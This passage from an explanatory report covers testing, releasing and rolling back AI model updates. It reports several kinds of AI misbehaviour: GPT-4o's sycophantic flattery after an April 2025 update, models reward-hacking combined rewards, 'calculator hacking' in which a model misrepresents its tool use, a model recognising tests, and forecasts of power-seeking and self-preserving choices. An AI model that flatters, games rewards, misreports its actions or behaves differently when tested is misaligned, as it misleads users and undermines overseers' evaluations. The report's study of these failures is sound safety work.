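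The method protects only the kinds of question in the training examples. It can also teach the new model some of the old one's mistakes, because step 4 follows the old model even when that model was wrong too. And it requires the weights, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

A related method for models that choose between categories preserves the old model's margins, meaning how far its chosen answer was ahead of the alternatives. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) applies this to image classifiers, where a small shift can overturn an answer that was only slightly ahead. Written answers are harder to protect because, according to *FlipGuard* (2024), it is often unclear during training whether generated text is good.

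Some researchers instead keep both models running and choose between their answers case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). It is hard to know which answer to trust. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. When they picked the requests on which the new model was least confident, they caught 40% of negative flips in school mathematics in one upgrade. In another upgrade, the same method caught no negative flips in programming, because the new model was often confident in programs that failed their tests.

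None of the signals tested worked best everywhere. Sending a request back can also discard a correct new answer. Only one of the three cases examined showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, and that case had just 17 negative flips.

### Comparing two models

The most direct way to compare the models is to give both the same questions and examine the answers that differ. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important tasks and past failures, which engineers rerun whenever they change the model, the prompt, the search method or the documents it searches. A frozen set makes results comparable over time but can't contain problems nobody has thought of. *RADE* therefore recommends adding fresh questions for each update.

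Researchers can also look for changes inside the models, an approach known as model diffing. One tool for this, the crosscoder, works roughly like this:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their internal activity.
2. Train a single dictionary of features, or recurring patterns in the activity, that can reconstruct both recordings.
3. Compare how strongly each feature contributes to each model. A feature that contributes to only one of them may be something the update added or removed.

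Comparing a model's internals before and after an update could reveal a change that no test question triggers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that such comparisons have already helped expose the mechanisms behind emergent misalignment, and it extends the method to models with different architectures.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that crosscoders can make a feature shared by both models look new. This happens because training favours using as few features as possible, which can shrink a feature's contribution to the old model to zero even though the old model uses it. Standard crosscoders also tend to learn shared features and overlook those unique to one model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that existing versions aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Even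 a correct result shows only that a feature has changed, so engineers still have to find out what it does to the model's answers.

### Compatibility checks before an upgrade

A company that rents a model can't inspect its weights, but it can refuse to adopt a new version until that version passes the company's own tests. Chishti and colleagues propose a contract that sets out what the application needs, a separate group of tests for each risk, and a gate that blocks the upgrade if any group falls below its limit, even if other groups improve. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database programs should pass their tests, every structured output should have the right format, and no program should have a security violation.

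The number of tests matters as much as the limit. By the same rule that gives the size of a canary, the engineers need about 300 outputs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts that they ran by hand three to five times each. Login and database functions mostly stayed stable between versions, but tasks with structured output changed more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign that the provider had silently changed the model. With so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the failure. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a set of prompts covers enough of a model's behaviour.

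A company can refuse an upgrade only for a while. *AI Assurance* says that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, so a company that rejects one version still has to find another that passes.

When a model can act as well as answer, checks on an update have to cover the model's permissions and the means of stopping it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm. The checks covered whether the rest of the system could still call each new skill, whether the existing safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had become unsafe, and whether the robot could still stop and recover. Over six rounds of upgrades, installing every new version without checks gave a 72.9% task success rate, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4%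 and there were no unsafe activations.

Qin and colleagues tested each new version in isolation and also ran it in shadow mode, in which it received the working system's inputs but did not control the robot. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated testing had missed. Some faults still appeared only after activation, and rollback succeeded in 79.8% of those cases. The experiments ran in a simulation, where the researchers had defined what counted as unsafe. An operator whose model answers customers' questions has no such definition for most of the model's answers.

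## Combining or separating changes to an AI model

A model's developer decides what goes into a new version, and a company that rents the model can only accept or refuse it. A developer with ten improvements could train a separate version for each, but developers usually combine them because every version needs its own training run and tests. As in the earlier bundle-size model, a high fixed cost per version favours large bundles.

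OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a base model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The engineers often test many small adjustments to this process independently, combine them in one updated model, and evaluate that model before launch.

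Combining changes in training makes them hard to separate later. They end up in the same weights, so removing one usually means training again without it.

Some changes also work only in combination. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for a model that uses tools, describes a run that kept only the reward for accurate answers. The model began calling its tools excessively, and the researchers stopped the run at about step 600. A developer who introduced the accuracy reward in one release and the supporting rewards in a later one would have had a bad version in between.

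### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

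This could happen if, for example, the primary signal scored a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while each of three new signals scored the flattering answer one point higher and took 20% of the total weight from the primary signal.

| New signals added | Weight on the primary signal | Frank answer's lead in total score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 1.0 |
| **One** | 80% | 0.6 |
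| **Two** | 60% | 0.2 |
| **Three** | 40% | −0.2 |

Each of the three new signals would pass a separate test, because the frank answer still scores well above the flattering one when only one signal is added. When all three are added together, training rewards flattery.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its statements gives results for the model with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

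#### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

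The harmful combined effect was therefore present in a model that OpenAI had examined before launch. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test didn't measure it in enough detail. Releasing the changes one at a time would not have fixed these measurement problems. It might have given the testers a smaller difference to consider, or let sycophancy rise too gradually for anyone to object.

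The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the model over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that its behaviour was unacceptable. Every user already had the update when this monitoring began, so the results came too late to limit how many people received it.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without new weights. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Returning to the old weights also removed any improvement from the fresher data.

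OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers test them early.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

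| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower default reasoning effort** | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| **Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning** | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| **System prompt instruction to write less** | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the changes responsible were all in the product built around the models, not in the model weights. Companies that connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected.

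Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the screen appeared frozen. Tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse answers but much shorter waits. However, users said they preferred the better answers.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can refer to it later. Anthropic meant to clear this record once, after an hour without activity, to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. But a bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive.

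Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because the changes affected different traffic at different times. Between 26 March and 7 April, a user who returned to an idle session could experience both earlier faults, while one who kept the high-effort setting and never paused for an hour experienced neither. Complaints began in early March, when only the effort setting had changed, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

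#### Experiments that hid the bug

Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions built for the public. The bug had already got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding its cause took more than a week.

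The system prompt instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt and testing again each time. On one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

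Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so this case may also involve an interaction between changes. Anthropic introduced the instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model that day received new weights and a new prompt together, and could not have told which had changed the answers.

Anthropic's three causes may not explain every complaint. InfoQ mentions users who objected that Claude Code was passing tasks to a cheaper model, and Anthropic's report did not address this complaint. But Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files found that the model was doing less research before editing code, and InfoQ judged that the symptoms she described closely matched the three causes.

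### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic had dealt with similar overlapping faults in August 2025, including the misrouted requests and stray characters mentioned in the previous section. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

From 5 August, a routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected only 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers. That change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August. The traffic change would have been harmless without the routing bug.

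The stray characters came from a faulty server setting on 25 August. At about the same time, engineers changed the code that picks each next token. In December 2024, they had added a workaround because the code sometimes dropped the most probable token. They now believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, in which a fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

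As in the 2026 case, the faults were in the surrounding software, not the weights. Each fault caused different symptoms on different equipment, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

### Joint effects and separate causes

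| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location of the fault** | New weights | Routing, server settings and token selection | Reasoning setting, session history and system prompt |
| **How the changes arrived** | Together | Separately, with overlaps | Separately, with some overlap |
| **Main difficulty** | Nobody measured the joint effect | Several causes produced mixed symptoms | Several causes produced mixed symptoms |
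| **Repair** | Return to the old weights | Fix or reverse each change | Fix or reverse each change |

Developers who bundle changes can miss a joint effect if they rely on tests of the separate changes. Staging can also obscure which change caused an effect if different teams run their stages without coordination. A gradual rollout helps with attribution only when someone knows which users had which changes at a given time.

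An operator can keep one dated record of every change to the weights, prompt, tools and serving software. The record should include internal experiments, since one of them helped hide a bug in Claude Code. The operator can also withhold recent changes from a small group of users to check whether a complaint is related to those changes.

Google's advice to test one release at a time avoids overlaps, but it is slow. Engineers can instead plan the overlaps. For example, if they give each of three software changes to a separately chosen random half of 80,000 users, there will be eight groups of about 10,000. To measure one change, they compare all 40,000 users who have it with the 40,000 who don't. The other two changes are equally common in both groups, so they don't bias the comparison. The engineers can also compare the eight groups to look for interactions between the changes.

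Testing every combination of changes works well for prompts and settings, which an operator can switch on separately. For three changes to training, the developer would first have to train eight models, one for each combination.

### Accumulation and interaction

Several changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, even if they don't affect each other. Suppose a developer rejects any update that raises the share of flattering answers by more than 5 percentage points. Changes A, B and C each add 2 points. The table compares a case in which these effects simply add up with one in which A and B also interact.

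| Changes in the model | Rise with accumulation only | Rise if A and B interact |
|---|---|---|
| **A, B or C alone** | 2 | 2 |
| **A and B** | 4 | 7 |
| **A and C, or B and C** | 4 | 4 |
| **All three** | 6 | 9 |

With accumulation only, the three changes pass alone but fail together. Their combined effect of 6 is the sum of their separate effects, so the developer could have predicted the failure by adding up the individual test results. No single change causes the failure by itself, and leaving out any one of them brings the update back under the limit.

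If A and B interact, adding the separate results predicts a rise of 6 when the actual rise is 9. Leaving out C doesn't help, because A and B still cause a rise of 7. The developer has to leave out A or B, or change one of them so that they no longer interact.

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of a model that recommends products, uses the standard formula for an interaction between two changes:

interaction = *M*₁₁ − *M*₁₀ − *M*₀₁ + *M*₀₀

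Here *M* is the measured result, and the two digits show whether each change is present (1) or absent (0). For A and B, the interaction is 7 − 2 − 2 + 0, or 3 points.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. If two changes each raise a fault rate from 1% to 2% on their own, and together raise it to 4%, the formula gives an interaction of 1 percentage point. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because each change doubles the rate whether or not the other is present.

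Separate releases don't prevent small declines from adding up, as the earlier example of processor use showed. If the developer releases A, B and C in successive months, each version may be only 2 points worse than the one before, which is acceptable, but the third is 6 points worse than the original. The developer therefore also needs to compare every new version with a fixed older one.

### Studies of combined training changes

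OpenAI's explanation is plausible because researchers have seen combined rewards go wrong in controlled training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with three rewards that were each reasonable: one for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for suitable length. They added the rewards together with equal weight.

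With this sum, a wrong answer in the right format and length scores 2, while a correct answer with the wrong format and length scores only 1. Format and length are easier to learn, so the model improved on those first. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Once most of the model's attempts were short and correctly formatted but wrong, training had few correct answers left to reinforce.

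Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.9% on three sets of mathematics problems before this training and 37.5% after it. Yuan and colleagues also tried continually adjusting the weights to favor rewards that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving, which raised accuracy to 60.7%. However, the average of the accuracy, format and length scores was higher with equal weights (75.4) than with adjusted ones (66.8), so a team that watched only this average would have chosen the model that was worse at mathematics.

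The same equal weights helped another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started with much lower accuracy and improved from 8.5% to 15.9%. So a combination of rewards tested on one model may behave differently on another.

*What Broke & Why* also found a drawback to simple sums. Its training method used a gate that tied the supporting rewards to a correct answer. With a plain sum in place of the gate, the model did not collapse, but it performed worse. Some of the runs that removed the reward signals one at a time had not finished when the paper was published. Even a simple ablation of a training method can require more resources than a project has.

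#### When the order of changes matters

Developers can also alter a finished model in several steps. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of alteration:

- **Editing** replaces particular facts, such as an outdated answer to a question.
- **Compression** makes a model smaller or cheaper to run.
- **Unlearning** removes dangerous or unwanted knowledge.

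Compression often damaged earlier edits and could make later unlearning less effective. The order also mattered. With the editing method MEMIT and the compression method Wanda, the success of the edits differed by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 depending on which came first. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not differ between the two orders, so an engineer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

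Some combinations caused little trouble. For example, the unlearning method RMU worked almost equally well before or after editing. Methods with the same purpose could also differ. With edits made by ordinary fine-tuning, the order changed the result by 0.36 for the compression method GPTQ but by only 0.04 for another, AWQ.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so their exact figures may not apply to much larger models. The order of changes probably still matters in those models, and this adds to the testing needed. Ten changes made one after another can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, so the practical course is to choose one order, test the resulting model, and test again if the order changes.

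### Test designs for ten changes

A developer with ten training changes has to decide how many partial versions to train. The table uses an invented cost of $50,000 per test run. The developer needs the unchanged model and the complete bundle anyway, so the table leaves out their costs, except that it counts the bundle in designs that may include it.

| Design | Runs | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
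| **One at a time** | 10 | $500,000 | The effect of each change alone |
| **Leave one out** | 10 | $500,000 | The effect of removing each change from the full bundle |
| **Small fractional factorial** | 16 | $800,000 | Each change's average effect, if interactions are small |
| **Larger fractional factorial** | 32 | $1.6 million | Each change's average effect, even if pairs interact |
| **All pairs** | 45 | $2.25 million | Interactions between two changes, when combined with the one-at-a-time runs |
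| **Large fractional factorial** | 128 | $6.4 million | Average effects and all pair interactions, if larger groups don't interact |
| **Every combination** | 1,024 | $51.2 million | All interactions |

Testing each change separately is a sensible start because it lets the developer remove changes that are bad in themselves. The developer can then add up the ten results and compare the sum with the measured effect of the full bundle. A large gap shows that some of the changes interact. A small gap is weaker evidence that they don't, because harmful and helpful interactions can cancel out.

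Leaving out one change at a time is more useful when the full bundle has already failed, because it identifies a change that the fault depends on. It can miss the cause when either of two changes is enough to produce the fault, since removing one leaves the other. If the developer needs only one way to make the bundle pass, the search by halves described earlier takes fewer runs.

#### How a fractional factorial works

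A full factorial experiment tests every combination of changes. A fractional factorial experiment tests a subset of the combinations, chosen so that each change is present in half the runs and absent in the other half.

For three changes, the developer can train four models instead of eight: one with A, one with B, one with C, and one with all three. To estimate the effect of A, the developer compares the two models that have it with the two that don't. In the accumulation example, the average rise is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 points with A and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 points without it, so the estimated effect is 2 points, which is correct.

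Because it tests fewer combinations, this design can't distinguish the effect of A from an interaction between B and C. If B and C interact and add another 3 points, the model with all three changes shows a rise of 9 points. The same comparison then gives A an effect of 3.5 points, although its real effect is still 2. Testing a larger fraction of the combinations removes more of these ambiguities.

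Factorial designs also use each run more efficiently. Two training runs with the same settings can produce models with slightly different scores because of random choices during training. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. A one-at-a-time test compares one model with one other, so its result has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 16-run design compares eight models with eight others for each change, which reduces the standard error to 0.5 points.

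A developer can reduce the work by concentrating on changes that are likely to affect each other. If three of the ten changes are reward signals, testing every combination of those three takes eight runs. *CONCORD-Rec* took this approach, training all eight combinations of three components and then adding a fourth only to the best combination and the most informative comparisons. Testing every combination of the four would have taken 16 models.

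Developers can also try combinations on smaller models or with shorter training, but the results may not carry over. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found similar patterns across three models of similar size, except when they combined editing with compression. Developers therefore still have to test the full-size candidate.

#### Enough questions to see the effect

Extra models don't help if the evaluation is too small. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that scores a model's answers on several qualities without training it. The full method got 73% of 100 questions right, and versions without one of the qualities got between 71% and 75%. The researchers concluded that no component was individually essential. (Their text gives the largest change as 4 points, but their figures show only 2.)

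With 100 questions, the margin of error was about 8.7 points, so these results can't rule out a loss of several points. Detecting a drop from 73% to 71% takes about 7,900 questions per version, by the sample-size formula used earlier for canaries. Fewer questions can be enough if both versions answer the same ones, because engineers can then compare the versions question by question.

Developers can ablate a system prompt without retraining the model. They only need to run the evaluations again, so the expense of training is no reason to skip ablations. After the Claude Code investigation, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line.

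### Planned changes to medical AI

Medical device regulators have already had to consider separate and combined changes to AI models. In the United States, a manufacturer may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a device, such as retraining a model used to find tumours in scans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead describe its planned changes and tests in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

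In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers test the entire device after each change and, where applicable, test the planned changes together. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original guards against small changes adding up over successive versions.

The plan must also contain an impact assessment. For this, the FDA asks manufacturers to do the following:

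1. Compare the device with each change made individually to the device with no changes.
2. Discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias.
3. Explain how the planned tests will continue to ensure that the device is safe and effective.
4. Discuss how making one change affects the making of another.
5. Describe the cumulative impact of all the changes.

The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria beforehand. If a change fails them and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer may retrain a model to detect possible cancers faster, as long as its sensitivity and specificity (how well it recognises people with and without the disease) stay above set levels.

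Such plans are optional, and the guidance is not legally binding. It leaves the test design to the manufacturer, so it doesn't require testing all pairs of changes or running a factorial experiment. In *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, FDA advises them to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify, which limits the number of combinations to test. Three planned changes produce eight possible versions of the device, and a manufacturer may be able to test them all.

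## Releasing and withdrawing a model in stages

After a developer chooses the changes for a new version of a model, it has to decide who gets that version first. A model can fail without producing an error message, so the operator needs a way to judge the new version's answers at every stage, and a way to restore the previous version if they are worse.

### The stages available

Few releases use all of these stages, and the order can vary.

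| Stage | Who sees the new answers | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline tests** | Engineers | Faults on prepared questions | Questions nobody thought to ask |
| **Shadow running** | Engineers | Behaviour on today's real questions | How users respond to the answers |
| **Internal use** | Employees | Trouble in long, real tasks | Problems of customers who are unlike the staff |
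| **Invited testers** | Selected outsiders, often specialists | Weaknesses that take skill to find | How often ordinary users would meet them |
| **A/B test** | A random share of users | Differences in what users do and how they rate answers | Slow effects, and anything nobody measures |
| **Limited access** | Chosen customers, or everyone with some abilities blocked | Real use under close watch | Behaviour of the people and tasks left out |
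| **General release** | Everyone | Rare faults and effects of scale | What the old model would have done, unless some users keep it |

#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new model receives copies of customers' questions, but only the engineers see its answers. Suppose the online service with a million daily sessions shadows 1% of them. After a day, its engineers can compare 10,000 pairs of answers from the old and new models without having exposed customers to the new model's mistakes.

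The comparison is weaker for long conversations because a customer's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so the engineers never learn how the customer would have replied to the new model. Tools are another difficulty. If both models can issue refunds, some customers will be refunded twice unless the engineers give the shadow model a dummy refund tool.

Cisco uses shadow running for the learned detectors it sells to block attacks on language models. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, explain that a retrained detector may start to block harmless requests that the old one allowed, which would interrupt customers' work. Cisco therefore never replaces a detector in place. It installs the new version beside the old one and goes through these steps:

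1. Run both versions on a stored collection of prompts and review the cases where they differ.
2. Correct systematic mistakes.
3. Run the new version in shadow mode in the live service.
4. Move customers over gradually, keeping the old version available for rollback.

This process takes days to weeks. For urgent threats, Cisco writes simple text-matching rules, whose effects are easier to predict, and releases them while it retrains the detector. This lets it respond quickly without rushing out a new model. Swanda and colleagues don't report how many faults each step of the process caught.

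#### A/B tests

An A/B test is the first stage in the table to measure how users respond to the new model compared with the old. The engineers should assign each user to one model for the whole test, because a user who switches between models from day to day can't give a clear reaction to either.

The result of a staged release depends on what the engineers count. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that users may like a model whose behaviour is bad for them. For a customer-service model, the number of customers who come back with the same problem within a week would be a better measure than the number who click thumbs-up.

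#### Judging answers that cause no errors

People can't read every answer a model gives, so operators often use a second model, called a grader, to look for bad ones. The grader's mistakes can hide a decline in quality. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 2% of the good ones. It then flags 2.88% of all answers, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers are bad. If a new model doubles the share of bad answers to 2%, the share flagged rises to 3.76%, an increase of only about 31%.

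To correct for this, people can check a random sample of flagged answers from each model, along with some that the grader passed. The engineers should also base the limit that stops the rollout on confirmed bad answers.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can test a model on realistic questions even before shadow running. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. A grader counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and OpenAI uses that rate as its forecast for the released model.

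One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the study's method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

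The predicted sizes were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live service, which an engineer may be able to fix.

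Tool calls are harder to replay than text, because the result of a command depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the tools' outputs. At first, a model asked to identify the real record chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original records, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

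Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in a similar way, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. But the test uses imitations of any tools that make changes, so it doesn't measure delays or side effects in the bank's real systems. Nubank uses the test to screen out bad candidates and still bases the decision to deploy on results from real customers.

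### When a small stage fails to predict the full one

Increasing the size of a canary helps with rare faults, but several other problems depend on time or on who is using the model.

A short A/B test can miss effects that take months to appear. If a new model gives such confident advice that customers gradually stop checking it, satisfaction might rise in the first week and serious mistakes might appear only in the third month. A two-week test would record only the rise. To detect the later effects, the operator can keep a small random group on the old model for several months after general release and compare it with customers on the new one.

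A week without problems among 1% of users is weak evidence about a month with all of them, because users adapt. If one attacker finds a way around a model's refusals and publishes it, thousands of people can use it the next day. An ordinary user who trusts the model with short emails in its first week may give it a whole project in its tenth.

A small first stage can miss problems that appear only when many agents (models that act through tools) run together. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 agents that book delivery slots, and starts with 100. The first 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that could interfere with each other, while all 10,000 form about 50 million, so the 1% stage tests only about 0.01% of the possible pairs. If every agent picks the cheapest slot at the same moment, 100 agents may cause no trouble, but 10,000 may overload the depot. The engineers can simulate all 10,000 agents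 or limit how many may act on one resource.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real use. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real use. These results are a good reason to include real questions in the evidence for a release, although the experiment doesn't show how much recognition changed the model's behaviour.

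Replaying conversations can still miss very rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million ends in disaster, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a disaster.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test set. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Each prompt therefore has a probability, *p*, of producing a harmful answer, even if none has appeared in testing.

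The method has four steps:

1. Estimate *p* for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points will often lie near a straight line.
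4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in 10,000, or one in a million, would exceed.

A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log *p* for the worst prompt by the same fraction, which is one half in this invented example.

| Number of prompts | Probability of harm from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| **100** | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **1,000** | 1 in 1,000 |
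| **10,000** | 3% |
| **100,000** | 18% |
| **1,000,000** | 42% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answers, but in a deployment with a million prompts, the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer almost half the time it was used.

Low probabilities can also add up even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

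#### How accurate the forecasts were

For misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples of them to predict the worst prompt in larger samples. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release the model.

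They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, suggests using the method to predict risks at millions of queries from a few thousand. The tests of the worst prompt stopped at 90,000 queries, so predictions for millions are still extrapolations. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

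Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. This misses answers that give the same information in different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear often enough to count, and then corrects the count for the steering.

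#### A test on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

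This can happen when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. Suppose almost all attacks on the online service's model are clumsy requests, but one in 5,000 uses a much more effective trick. A test set of 500 prompts will probably contain only clumsy requests. Their scores may fall on a perfectly straight line, but that line describes the clumsy requests rather than the more effective trick.

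Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They fine-tune it on many sets of prompts and penalise the difference between the forecast from a small part of each set and the worst results in the rest. In an artificial game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut it about threefold. Their models had at most 8 billion weights. The training can only prepare a model for kinds of prompt that somebody has collected.

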